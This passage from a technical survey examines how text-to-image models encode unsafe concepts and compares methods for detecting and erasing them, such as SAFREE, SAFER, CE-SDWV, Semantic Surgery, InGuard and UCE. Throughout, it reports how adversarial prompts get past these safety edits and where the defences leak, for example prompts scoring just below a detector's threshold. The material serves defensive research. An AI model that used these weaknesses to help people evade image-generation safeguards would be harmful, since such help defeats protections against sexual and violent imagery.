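| GuardT2I | 71.0% | 7.8% |
| Latent Guard | 50.2% | 14.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 29.8% | 0.1% |

A version fitted without adversarial prompts still flagged at least 98% of the prompts in each of the five adversarial collections. Inside the encoder, adversarial prompts resemble ordinary unsafe prompts, even though they can look like nonsense to a person. Heads from a single layer often gave high accuracy. The middle layers did best in the CLIP encoders and the later layers in T5.

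Some of this accuracy may come from the style of the prompts. The harmless prompts are all plain COCO captions, whereas many of the unsafe ones come from I2P, whose prompts often contain artists' names and style terms. A detector that recognized only this difference in style would score well on the test. AEIOU flagged over 96% of the I2P prompts, but when *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ran I2P through Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier judged only 35.6% of the pictures inappropriate. AEIOU also flagged 91.7% of unsafe prompts and 2.8% of harmless ones after training on just five of each, which is surprisingly few examples for a category as varied as unsafe content.

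But style can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues used the head directions to find the words that contributed most to a prompt's score, then deleted those words from 100 explicit prompts. The number of unsafe pictures fell from 87 to 5.

### From detection to removal

The same paper shows that good detection does not guarantee good removal. Wang and colleagues subtracted a growing share of each head's component along u, at every position of the prompt. Subtracting all of it is an orthogonal projection inside each head. The number of unsafe pictures fell steadily, and the CLIP score fell only slightly. But the altered vectors no longer resembled those the denoiser was trained to use, and the pictures often became worse. For a prompt about a man with a bloody face, the blood gradually came to look like oil, and some dirty marks remained even after the full subtraction. Wang and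 colleagues conclude that the method helps interpret the encoder but cannot be used directly to erase concepts.

Wang and colleagues attacked the detector by searching for prompts whose embeddings resembled those of explicit prompts but whose scores stayed below the threshold. Human judges found that 28% of the attempts produced unsafe pictures, compared with 75% when the model had no such detector. The rate fell to 6% after Wang and colleagues added 25 of the successful prompts to the training data, with extra weight. The successful attacks show that a prompt can have a low average component along these directions and still produce the content. The directions classify the prompts people usually write very well, but they don't contain everything in the embedding that the denoiser can use.

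### How the prompt's meaning reaches the padding

*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that CLIP's padding takes in information from the words because the encoder lacks the padding mask that language models use to exclude padding from attention.

When asked for "a man without glasses", Stable Diffusion usually draws the glasses. Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, tried to remove the glasses by setting parts of the text encoder's output to zero. The glasses stayed when only the vector at "glasses" was zero, and also when that vector was kept and all the end-of-text embeddings were zero. They disappeared only when both were zero, which often changed other parts of the picture too. The word's vector and the end-of-text embeddings can therefore each produce the glasses without the other, so an edit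 to either one alone would appear to have no effect.

The end-of-text embeddings are also highly repetitive. Placed side by side as the columns of a matrix Ψ, they can be written as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size:

Ψ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece has rank one, so keeping the first eight gives a matrix of rank eight. In a test with 100 images, Li and colleagues found that an average rank of 7.83 was enough to reproduce almost the same picture, with a structural similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 means identical.

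This low rank describes the vectors of one prompt and doesn't mean that a concept has low rank across prompts. If all the end-of-text embeddings in each prompt were identical, Ψ would have rank one for every prompt, but the repeated vector could point in a different direction each time. A fixed projection that removes a concept has to cover all the directions the concept takes across prompts, and repetition within each prompt doesn't limit how many there are.

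Li and colleagues removed glasses or a beard by computing directions separately for each prompt. They formed a matrix from the vector of the unwanted word and all the end-of-text embeddings, then set its two largest components to zero. When they zeroed the 70 smallest instead, the unwanted object remained. The largest components contain what the end-of-text embeddings have in common, which includes the man as well as his glasses. The man probably still appears because the vector for "man" is not in the matrix and stays unchanged.

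Later papers disagree about how much the padding contributes. *STEDiff* (2026) finds that in complex prompts the later padding vectors drift away from the one at the end marker and lose some of the context. According to *Uncovering the Text Embedding*, the word vectors carry most of the content and the padding mainly affects style. *Padding Tone* (2025) tests the end marker and the padding separately by generating pictures from only part of the prompt embedding and filling the other positions with vectors from an empty sequence. In Stable Diffusion 2, the end marker alone gave a CLIP score of 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the full embedding. The padding alone scored almost as low as an empty prompt.

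The difference from Li and colleagues' result may come from the choice of padding token. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads with copies of the end marker, whereas Stable Diffusion 2 pads with an ordinary vocabulary entry. CLIP is trained to summarize the caption in its output at the end marker, wherever the caption ends, but not in its outputs at other tokens. Further copies of the end marker therefore probably produce similar summaries. In both models, at least one position that doesn't correspond to a word in the prompt can hold most of the prompt's meaning.

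### Concepts that no word names

A prompt can ask for nudity without naming it, for example by requesting a photo of a person whose clothes are missing. Chen and colleagues used a prompt of this kind to see which positions carried the implied concept. They set the attention from image locations to some or all of the end-of-text positions to zero, leaving the vectors unchanged. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew a clothed person when all those positions were switched off, but a nude when only one or two were left on.

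Removing attention is a cleaner intervention than setting vectors to zero. A zero vector has a key of zero, so its attention score is zero, but the softmax still gives it some weight, which reduces the weight on other positions. When Chen and colleagues zeroed the attention instead, the remaining positions kept their original weights.

Surprisingly few positions are needed to restore the concept. If attention were spread evenly over 70 end-of-text positions, two of them would provide only 3% of the original signal. Either most of the attention goes to a few positions, or the denoiser can produce the concept from a faint signal that classifier-free guidance then amplifies. In both cases, an eraser that cleans most of the end-of-text embeddings but misses one or two may have very little effect.

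Without the end-of-text embeddings, the model still drew glasses but not the implied nudity. This is probably because "glasses" has its own word vector, whereas the implied concept depends on a combination of words. The vector at "clothes" could in principle encode that combination, since "clothes" follows the word that negates it, but it apparently did not encode enough for the denoiser to draw a nude.

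A larger test points the same way as this simple example. In the first stage of their erasure method, Chen and colleagues edited the cross-attention layers so that unsafe embeddings would act like safe ones. The attack success rate, averaged over four sets of adversarial prompts, was 53.1% when the edit used only the vectors of words that name the concept and 9.8% when it used the end-of-text embeddings instead.

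The embeddings can therefore hold a concept at positions where no word names it. Deleting a word from the prompt, or projecting a direction out of the vector at that word, does not change the end-of-text embeddings unless the encoder processes the changed prompt again. An operation on the encoder's output therefore has to cover every position. Directions computed from the vectors of explicit words may also not match the directions of an implied concept at the end of the prompt.

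The words closest to a prompt in CLIP's embedding space can also be a poor guide to the images CLIP associates with it. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) adjusted random noise until CLIP's vector for the resulting image matched its vector for a prompt. For the prompt "A beautiful landscape", Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged the result in three separate attempts. Of 11,913 words, the 20 closest to the prompt were all harmless, but several of those closest to the image were not.

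This is weak evidence about Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose denoiser never receives the pooled embedding. The safety checker also uses a CLIP image encoder, so it may make the same errors as the model being tested. The checker flagged far fewer images from prompts with celebrities' names when Kazemi and colleagues switched to a CLIP model with different training data, so the associations depend partly on the data. Still, a list of unsafe words could miss associations that CLIP learned from pictures.

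### Tracing a concept through the encoder and the denoiser

Causal tracing is a way to find the layers that matter to a concept by corrupting the model's input and restoring one layer's values at a time. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied it to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They generated a picture normally and recorded every layer's values. They then added random noise to the token embedding of the subject, such as an artist's name, so that the picture no longer matched the caption. Finally, they ran the model again with the noisy embedding, but copied in one layer's values from the normal run. If the picture matched the caption again, they called that layer a causal state.

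In the text encoder, they found only one causal state, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, and it was the same for objects, styles, colors and actions. In "a painting in the style of Van Gogh", that token is "Gogh". Editing that layer removed styles and objects, while the same edit in any of the other 11 layers had little effect.

The finding of a single causal state and the evidence that end-of-text embeddings also hold the concept can both hold, because tracing mainly identifies where a concept enters the encoder, whereas Li and colleagues examined where it ends up. The noise starts at the subject's word, and each layer passes more of it to later positions. Repairing the word in the first layer probably works because most of the noise hasn't spread yet. Repairing the same position in a later layer leaves the noise that has already reached other positions. Tracing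 also needs a subject word to damage, so it can't give a comparable location for a concept that the prompt only implies.

Basu and colleagues found causal states throughout the denoiser's 70 layers rather than at a single entry point, and their locations differed by attribute. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colors or actions, while a cross-attention layer in the middle mattered only for actions. Even when they added noise to the whole text embedding, restoring the clean activations in certain layers brought the picture close to the original. Some of the information that determines the picture is therefore available inside the denoiser once generation is under way.

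The result for the encoder does not extend to all models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found the single causal state again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SD-XL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or DeepFloyd, which uses Google's T5. They concluded that it appears only when a model's sole text encoder is CLIP. In the denoisers, causal states were dense in the earlier Stable Diffusion models but made up only about 5% of the layers in SD-XL, and DeepFloyd had no strong ones.

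Basu and colleagues did find small groups of layers that control a concept when they swapped prompts in some layers instead of repairing a damaged model. They gave a few neighboring cross-attention layers the embedding of a second prompt that omitted the style or object, while the other layers kept the original. Changing two layers was enough to remove a style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and SD-XL required changing three of 70. Human raters confirmed the intended change in 92.6% of the image pairs they judged.

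These results are compatible with the wide spread that tracing found, because tracing tests whether repairing a layer can bring the concept back, whereas replacing a layer's input tests whether the picture depends on that input. DeepFloyd was again an exception, because its important layers changed with the prompt. Facts about the British monarch depended on layers starting at the sixth, and facts about the US president on layers starting at the twelfth. An edit at a fixed location may therefore work for some prompts about a subject and miss others.

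### T5 and language-model encoders

T5 reads text in both directions, so a word's vector can depend on the words after it as well as those before it. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) examined how T5 distributes meaning in the image model FLUX. They encoded a full prompt, kept the output vector of a single token and replaced the rest with vectors from an empty sequence. A vision-language model then checked whether the picture showed the item the token belonged to. For 89% of items, at least one token was enough by itself, and usually only one or two were. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", for example, "Gate" alone produced the whole bridge.

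Most items in the same prompt also stayed separate. In only 10.7% of 15,950 pairs, one item's vectors carried visible information about the other. CLIP instead gathered most of the meaning in one special token, leaving little in the word vectors.

On this evidence, a named concept may be easier to locate in T5's output than in CLIP's. But it is hard to predict which token in the name will hold the concept, and Kaplan and colleagues found no surface feature that reliably identified that token. When Basu and colleagues edited DeepFloyd using only the subject's last token, the edit failed because later tokens also held information about the subject. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that erasing a concept in FLUX through the attention to its keyword is fragile, because the match between words and positions can shift while the model still draws the concept.

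Context can also change what an ordinary word contributes. In "bats fly around a baseball stadium", the vector at "bats" came to represent baseball bats. Kaplan and colleagues replaced such vectors with ones computed from the phrase without its misleading context. This reduced misreadings in one FLUX model from 94% to 14% on prompts chosen because they caused this error. If unsafe content can arise from context in the same way, it may appear at a word that is harmless in other prompts. Kaplan and colleagues' main tests covered only nouns and adjectives for things a picture can show directly, so the results are weak evidence about implied content.

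FLUX's padding is nearly empty when it leaves the text encoder, but it can acquire concepts from the prompt later, inside the image network. *Padding Tone* repeatedly replaced the word vectors with empty ones inside that network, so that only the padding could influence the picture. The pictures had a CLIP score of 0.22, compared with 0.10 for an empty prompt and 0.33 for the full one. In one example, the padding made a living room look cozy but left out other details of the prompt.

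*Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trained classifiers on these changing text vectors in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which receives text from both CLIP and T5, to predict whether a requested object would be missing from the picture. Classifiers on the T5 positions were most accurate midway through generation, when those on 100 attention heads exceeded 77% accuracy. Classifiers on the CLIP positions performed poorly throughout. This suggests that the T5 positions are better for detecting whether an object is present.

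Gemma, the language model that supplies the text vectors for the image model SANA, reads from left to right as CLIP does, but Kaplan and colleagues found that it collects an item's meaning at the item's last token instead of concentrating it in one special token. Training can change where a language model holds this information. In a model that adapted LLaMA for image generation, *Padding Tone* found that images made from the padding alone matched the prompt better than images made from the words alone, with most of the information in the padding closest to the words.

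Several current image models use Qwen3-VL encoders, which also process text from left to right. Where these encoders stay frozen, a named concept would probably collect at the last token of its name, as in Gemma, before the image network spreads it further. However, these experiments did not include Qwen3-VL, and its long instructions and image inputs could make it distribute meaning differently.

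## Removing a concept from the prompt embedding

The text encoder copies a concept to many positions, so a method that edits the prompt embedding must specify which directions to remove, from which positions and at which denoising steps. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sets these separately for each prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Several later papers use the method as a baseline.

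### SAFREE step by step

The user lists short phrases for the unwanted concept. The encoder turns each phrase into one vector, and these vectors become the columns of a matrix C. The matrix P_C = C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ projects any vector onto the span of C's columns.

The next step finds the tokens that bring the concept into the prompt. SAFREE leaves out one token i at a time, averages the vectors of the others into p̄ᵢ, and measures how much of this average lies outside the concept subspace:

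dᵢ = ‖(I − P_C) p̄ᵢ‖

If removing token i moves the prompt embedding farther from the unwanted concept's subspace, that token probably expressed the concept. SAFREE flags the token when the distance after its removal, dᵢ, is more than 1% above the mean distance for the other tokens.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens with the vectors (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), and the concept subspace is the first axis. Without the first token, the average of the other two is (0, 1, 1), and its length outside the subspace is 1.41. Without the second, the average is (1, 0, 1), and its length outside the subspace is 1. Removing the third token also gives a length of 1, so SAFREE flags only the first token.

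If leaving out a token doesn't alter the other vectors, the score dᵢ doesn't depend on the token's own component along the concept. For example, changing the first vector from (2, 0, 0) to (0.1, 0, 0) would leave all three distances the same. The score measures how little a token adds outside the subspace, which is a good guide to the concept only if the tokens' vectors have similar lengths. *InGuard* (2026) uses a version that encodes the prompt again each time it replaces a token. Wang, Li and colleagues caution that this changes the other vectors too, so the distance doesn't directly measure how harmful the replaced token is.

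SAFREE then replaces each flagged vector p with

p_new = P_I (I − P_C) p

where P_I projects onto the span of the averages p̄ᵢ. The first projection removes the concept, and the second keeps the result within the range of vectors that the prompt already spans. Tokens without a flag keep their vectors.

The second projection can partly undo the first. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the concept is the first axis, the prompt spans only the line through (0.6, 0.8), and the flagged vector is (3, 4). Removing the concept gives (0, 4), but projecting back onto the line gives (1.92, 2.56), which restores 64% of the concept's original component. *InGuard* applies the projections in the opposite order and would end at (0, 4), which has no concept component but lies outside the prompt's span. A real prompt spans many more dimensions, so the size of the effect will vary. When that span has more dimensions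 than the concept subspace, it always contains nonzero vectors with no concept component, but applying each projection once usually doesn't produce one.

The last decision about the embedding is how long to use the altered version. SAFREE compares the original embedding with one in which it has projected every token, and computes a cutoff:

t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

The denoiser receives the altered embedding at steps up to t′ and the original one after that. The more the projection changes a prompt, the lower the cosine and the later the cutoff. But a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so t′ lies between 5 and 8.8, and in a typical run of 50 steps the denoiser receives the original embedding at most steps. Yoon and colleagues justify the cutoff with earlier findings that some denoising steps contribute more to unwanted content than others.

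### What the projection achieves alone

The concept can still reach the picture, for example through tokens that weren't flagged or steps that use the original embedding. Yoon and colleagues add that the random starting noise also shapes the picture, and that unsafe content usually appears in particular regions of the picture. SAFREE therefore also edits the image features inside the denoiser. It computes them with both embeddings, uses a Fourier transform to separate broad patterns from fine detail, and weakens some of the broad patterns. Yoon and colleagues write that SAFREE weakens the patterns that are smaller under the altered embedding than under the original, but their formula weakens the larger ones.

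They tested the parts separately on MMA-Diffusion and on P4D, another collection of adversarial prompts. The percentages are attack success rates for nudity.

| Version | P4D | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.7% | 95.7% | – | 31.3 |
| Flagged tokens blanked | 43.0% | 51.2% | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| Flagged tokens projected | 41.7% | 59.7% | 36.5 | 31.1 |
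| Projection with a step limit | 46.1% | 59.8% | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| Full SAFREE | 38.4% | 58.5% | 36.4 | 31.1 |

Projection alone produces nearly all of the reduction. The step limit slightly improves FID but lets more attacks through, and the filter on image features more than offsets that increase.

The second row of the table best shows where the concept is, because blanking a flagged token replaces its whole vector with one that has no content, whatever direction the concept had. 43% and 51% of the attacks still succeeded, so in those cases enough of the concept must have reached the denoiser through tokens that SAFREE didn't flag. On MMA-Diffusion, the attack success rate was 8.5 percentage points higher with projection than with blanking, so the flagged vectors still carried some of the concept after projection, either because it extends beyond the span of the chosen phrases or because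 the second projection put some of it back. Finding the right tokens seems to matter more to SAFREE's success than removing the right directions from them, and the main benefit of projection over blanking is slightly better pictures.

The full method also lowered the rate on I2P from 17.8% to 3.4% and on Ring-A-Bell from 83.1% to 11.4%. On prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for a few tokens to add to a prompt, the rate fell from 69.7% to 28.2%. MACE, which changes the model's weights, did better on all five sets, with rates between 2.3% and 18.3%, but its CLIP score was 29.4. SAFREE gave similar results on newer models. In Stable Diffusion 3, it lowered the rate on MMA-Diffusion from 52.8% to 16.5%, but on Ring-A-Bell only from 64.6% to 43.0%.

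SAFREE works less well for concepts that are hard to list as phrases. On the video model CogVideoX, it reduced the share of unsafe videos from 76% to 30% for sexual prompts, but only from 73% to 64% for racist ones, though both sets of prompts were small. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that prompts can still get past SAFREE if they imply unsafe content or build up to it step by step.

Removing an artist's style also affected other artists' styles. After SAFREE removed Van Gogh, GPT-4o picked him from five candidates for 35% of the pictures requested in his style, down from 95%. For the other four artists, the share it identified correctly fell from 95% to 85%. SAFREE also changed pictures in those artists' styles more than any of the four competing methods did.

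### Finding the directions from pictures or a vocabulary

Phrases chosen by hand may miss part of the concept. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAFER, a method that starts from a picture instead. It uses textual inversion, which adds an invented word to the vocabulary and adjusts its vector until prompts with that word reproduce the picture. SAFER then puts the word into many prompt templates, encodes the prompts and takes the first principal component of the resulting embeddings as the concept's direction.

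The method assumes that each prompt vector is a sum eᵢ = αᵢ v + oᵢ + κᵢ, where v is the concept, oᵢ is the object in the template and κᵢ is everything else. Chen and colleagues argue that the objects drop out of the calculation because they vary independently. Independence makes the products between different prompts' objects average to zero, but each oᵢ still has its own variance. The first component therefore matches v only if the concept is stronger than any direction in which the objects vary. It will also include anything else the prompts share, such as the templates' wording. Chen and colleagues found a large first component for both Monet and airplanes, which shows that the prompts share something, but not that they share only the concept.

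The pictures are better evidence. Removing the first component took away Van Gogh's style and kept the object, while removing a later component left traces of the style. Adding more of the first component to a plain prompt gradually produced the style. These results show that the direction has the expected effect on some prompts.

Removing Monet's style took more than one direction. A direction computed from prompts with his name failed when the prompt referred to the style of his water lilies. One computed from a water lily painting worked for that prompt but left traces of the style for "impression sunrise", another of his paintings. When Chen and colleagues added directions from several paintings, the style disappeared in all their examples. However, SAFER accepts a new painting only if it is similar enough to the first, so it may exclude the unusual works that would add most to the subspace.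 It also multiplies the projections one after another, which can restore part of an earlier direction when the directions are not orthogonal.

When the erased concept was an object, a classifier recognized it in 8.2% of pictures, down from 98.6%, and in 8.0% when the prompt used a synonym. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 98.6% to 91.1%. Erasing Van Gogh reduced similarity to his real paintings from 0.89 to 0.30, but the same measure for other artists also fell considerably, from 0.68 to 0.48. Chen and colleagues don't report FID, CLIP scores, or any test with adversarial prompts.

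*CE-SDWV* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) estimates a concept's directions from a vocabulary of related words. A language model writes the words and sentences that contain them. The text encoder processes the sentences, and CE-SDWV collects the output vectors at those words together with the end-of-text embeddings. For sexual content, this gave a matrix of 4,769 vectors. A singular value decomposition then orders the directions in the matrix by singular value, on the assumption that those with the largest values represent the concept.

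CE-SDWV edits every position in the prompt, which avoids SAFREE's problem of missed tokens. It appends each vector of the prompt to the matrix as an extra row, decomposes the matrix again, sets the k largest components to zero and reads the row back. Tu and colleagues call this adaptive, but algebraically it amounts to

c_new = c − V_k V_kᵀ c

where the columns of V_k are the k leading directions of the enlarged matrix. The extra row turned these directions by only 0.0056 degrees on average, so the method is almost exactly a fixed orthogonal projection of rank k.

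The number of directions made a large difference. The counts below are NudeNet's detections in pictures from the full I2P set, with the unmodified model in the first row.

| Directions removed | Detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 743 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| 1 | 314 | 13.52 | 30.88 |
| 3 | 243 | 13.56 | 30.87 |
| 5 | 84 | 13.66 | 30.80 |
| 7 | 78 | 13.78 | 30.51 |
| 9 | 62 | 14.21 | 30.43 |

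Removing one direction eliminates 58% of the detections and removing five eliminates 89%, but the next four eliminate only another 3%. Much of what the denoiser uses to draw nudity from I2P prompts therefore lies in a few directions, and adding more from the same vocabulary removes little of the rest. The total overstates some failures, because NudeNet also counts body parts such as feet, and 46 of the 84 remaining detections were bellies. However, detections of male genitals fell only from 7 to 6, so the vocabulary may have covered some parts of the concept poorly.

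Projection damaged the images, so Tu and colleagues added a repair step to CE-SDWV. During the last 20 of 50 denoising steps, the method adjusts the edited vectors to move the noise prediction back toward the original prompt's, but it removes the part of each adjustment that lies in the concept subspace. The repair improved FID from 16.89 to 13.66 (lower is better) and raised detections only from 78 to 84. When the adjustments could enter the concept subspace, detections rose to 134.

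This is useful evidence about the subspace because the original prediction contains the concept along with everything else. Moving toward that prediction along the five removed directions brought back much more nudity than moving along the other 763. But these were small adjustments made late in the process to restore detail, whereas an attacker would search for the concept from the first step.

Tu and colleagues also tested CE-SDWV on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of objects and styles, where it removed 96% of target styles and 91% of target objects and kept at least 98% of the others. However, the sentences that defined each subspace used the same template as the test prompts, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the method handles other phrasings.

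### Deciding how much to remove

A fixed projection edits every prompt, including those that have nothing to do with the concept. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, first estimate whether the concept is present. They rely on the idea that differences between embeddings carry meaning, as in the well-known analogy in which "king" minus "man" roughly equals "queen" minus "woman". They treat the whole prompt embedding as one long vector e and subtract the difference between the embedding of the concept's name and that of an empty prompt:

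e_new = e − ρ (e_concept − e_empty)

The strength ρ depends on the cosine α between e and the difference vector:

ρ = sigmoid((α − β) / 0.02)

For nudity, the threshold β is −0.06. A prompt with a cosine of −0.02 gets a strength ρ of 0.88, while one with −0.10 gets 0.12. Semantic Surgery leaves the prompt unchanged if ρ is below 0.5.

Unlike projection, subtraction leaves some of the concept if the amount is too small and pushes the vector past zero along the concept direction if it is too large. A concept's name also fills only the first few positions, so its end-of-text embeddings begin where a longer prompt still has words. Most of what the method subtracts therefore comes from end-of-text embeddings, even where the prompt has ordinary words. This may be one reason the method works, since those embeddings can carry a concept that no word in the prompt names.

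To remove several concepts, Xiong and colleagues encode the concepts' names as one comma-separated phrase. If they instead added the separate differences for "gull" and "sparrow", they would subtract the birds' shared features twice.

On I2P, Semantic Surgery reduced NudeNet's detections from 751 to 47, and to one with a feedback loop. The loop runs NudeNet on the finished picture and, if it finds nudity, generates the picture again with a stronger subtraction. Because NudeNet also does the final scoring, the result with the loop partly measures how well the method passes its own detector. The 47 detections without the loop better measure the effect of the embedding edit.

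Without the loop, the method also resisted adversarial prompts well, with an attack success rate of 1.05% on 380 Ring-A-Bell prompts and zero for UnlearnDiffAtk. But a prompt whose score falls just below the threshold reaches the denoiser unedited. The sigmoid is also nearly flat away from the threshold, so an attack that follows gradients through it would get little indication of how to lower the score. An attack designed to keep α low while preserving the concept would be a harder test.

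*InGuard* uses a different subspace for each type of risk. A small classifier takes the average of the prompt embedding and grades the prompt for sexual content, gore and five protected cartoon characters. The system blocks the worst prompts and leaves harmless ones unchanged. For those in between, it projects out a subspace built from 13 phrases for sexual content, 11 for gore or two for the character, in English and Chinese. It scores tokens much as SAFREE does, but gives each one a gradual weight instead of a yes-or-no flag, so a token slightly below the threshold gets a partial projection. The edited embedding is used for all denoising steps.

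The tests used five recent models, whose text encoders include Qwen3, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. A vision-language model judged how many unsafe pictures became safe and how many harmless ones changed in meaning.

| Model | Made safe, SAFREE | Made safe, *InGuard*'s projection | Harmless pictures altered, SAFREE | Harmless pictures altered, *InGuard*'s projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
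| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

*InGuard*'s projection does better on every model, but *InGuard* tests all the changes together. The gain could come from the choice of subspace, the gradual flag, the order of the projections or the larger number of steps. *InGuard* also sets a separate threshold for each model and type of risk.

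Even the better method leaves between a third and 70% of the unsafe pictures unsafe, and these prompts were not adversarial. Yet the classifier identified the correct one of six grades of sexual content from the same encoders' embeddings in at least 93% of cases. The larger language models that have replaced CLIP thus show the same gap between detection and removal as CLIP's attention heads. The image networks may be partly responsible, since those with a joint design modify the text vectors after the projection.

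The complete *InGuard* system reaches a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8%, but that figure counts blocked requests as safe. The rate also reflects the use of a detector that stops generation about halfway through if the emerging picture looks unsafe. *InGuard* identifies adversarial rewriting and the limited list of concepts as problems for future work.

### Robustness and image quality side by side

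The results below are all for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They can't be used as a ranking because no two of the papers used the same set of tests.

| Method | I2P prompts | Adversarial prompts | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | Success rate 3.4%, from 17.8% | Ring-A-Bell 11.4%, UnlearnDiffAtk 28.2% | CLIP score 31.1, from 31.3 |
| SAFER | 22 detections, from 376, on a subset | Not tested | Not reported |
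| CE-SDWV | 84 detections, from 743 | Ring-A-Bell 0.9%, UnlearnDiffAtk 8.5% | CLIP score 30.8, from 31.3; FID 13.7, from 14.0 |
| Semantic Surgery without feedback | 47 detections, from 751 | Ring-A-Bell 1.1%, UnlearnDiffAtk 0% | Not reported |
| Semantic Surgery with feedback | 1 detection, from 751 | Not tested | CLIP score 30.8, from 31.3; FID 12.2, from 14.0 |

SAFREE's rates are shares of attempts, while the detections are counts of body parts, and one picture can contain several. SAFER's count covers only the I2P prompts most likely to produce nudity. Yoon and colleagues computed SAFREE's FID of 36.4 on 1,000 pictures, using the unmodified model's output as the reference instead of real photographs, so that score can't be compared with the values in the table.

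Results differ widely between papers even when the tests look identical. Tu et al. and Xiong et al. both ran all the I2P prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6 to detect nudity. For AC, which trains the model to treat an unwanted concept as a harmless one, Tu et al. report 838 detections and Xiong et al. report 215. For ESD-u, another retraining method, they report 123 and 55. Because results vary this much between papers, Semantic Surgery's 47 detections against CE-SDWV's 84 are weak evidence that its edit is better.

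The figures for adversarial prompts vary even more between papers. Yoon and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 11.4% for SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell, but Xiong and colleagues measured 55.8% on a larger set of prompts from the same attack. Semantic Surgery and MACE had much lower rates on that larger set, at 1.05% and 3.95%. This comparison within one paper is more reliable than any between papers.

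Image quality scores are also difficult to interpret, because FID can improve even when a method interferes with harmless prompts. With nudity removed, Semantic Surgery had a better FID than the unmodified model but a worse CLIP score. An unedited prompt produces the same picture as before, so the changed scores suggest that the method edited a fair number of ordinary captions. When Xiong and colleagues removed 100 artistic styles instead, both scores were identical to the original model's, as one would expect if the threshold kept the method from acting on ordinary captions.

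### Retraining the text encoder

Another option is to retrain the encoder so that unsafe prompts produce the embeddings of safe ones. In its simplest form, the training minimizes

‖E(u) − E₀(s)‖² + λ ‖E(s) − E₀(s)‖²

where E₀ is the original encoder, E is the new one, u is an unsafe prompt and s is a safe counterpart. The first term moves the unsafe prompt and the second keeps the safe prompt where it was. This doesn't require the concept to form a subspace. In the earlier example of four points, where a linear eraser changes nothing, a retrained network could simply map the two unsafe points onto the safe ones. It can also learn to move prompts that imply a concept without naming it, provided the training data include enough of them.

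Safe-CLIP (2023) established the approach by fine-tuning CLIP on synthetic pairs of safe and unsafe captions and pictures, so that unsafe inputs moved toward their safe partners. Stable Diffusion 1.4 can use the resulting text encoder in place of the original. SafeR-CLIP (2025) addresses this training's damage to CLIP's general abilities. A fixed partner may be far from the unsafe input in the embedding space, so SafeR-CLIP moves the input to the closest safe alternative instead, which requires a smaller change to the encoder.

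DES, presented at NeurIPS 2025, was designed to defend against adversarial prompts. It retrains the encoder to move the embeddings of unsafe prompts into safe regions while preserving those of safe prompts. It also moves the embedding of the word "nudity" to a neutral one, to counter attacks that build their prompts around the direction of that word. Unlike SAFREE, DES adds no work when the model generates a picture.

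A projection removes its chosen directions from every possible input, but a retrained encoder offers no such algebraic guarantee. It has learned where to map the prompts in its training data and similar ones, while its output for an unusual string of tokens is not constrained.

AdvUnlearn, a related method, tries to close this gap by searching for adversarial prompts during training and fine-tuning the text encoder against them. In the figures that Tu and colleagues collected, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 21.1% of attempts against AdvUnlearn and 8.5% against CE-SDWV. AdvUnlearn also had a worse FID (19.3 versus 17.0). It did slightly better against Ring-A-Bell, which had a success rate of 0% against AdvUnlearn and 0.9% against CE-SDWV. The AdvUnlearn figures come from other papers, so small differences mean little, but they don't suggest that fine-tuning the encoder is clearly more robust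 than a rank-five projection.

Retraining the encoder is also less suitable for current models than it was for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their encoders are language models with billions of parameters, so retraining them takes more compute and risks damaging more general ability. The original encoders are also public, so anyone who runs the image model locally can restore the original.

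## Removing a concept from cross-attention

Edits to the key and value matrices are harder for a local user to undo than edits to the prompt embedding or the text encoder, because the matrices are part of the denoiser. Keys and values are linear in the prompt embedding, so a formula can produce the new matrices in seconds without training.

### A least-squares edit

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, derived the formula on which most later methods build. Their method, UCE, takes a list of embeddings to erase, each with a substitute, and a list of embeddings to preserve. For an artist's name the substitute might be the embedding of "art", and for nudity it is the embedding of an empty prompt. Let W₀ be one of the original key or value matrices and W its replacement. UCE chooses the W that minimizes

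Σ_i ‖W c_i − W₀ c_i*‖² + Σ_j ‖W p_j − W₀ p_j‖² + λ ‖W − W₀‖²

The first sum pushes the output for each erased embedding c_i toward the original model's output for its substitute c_i*. The second penalizes any change in the output for a preserved embedding p_j. The last term penalizes changes to the matrix equally in all directions.

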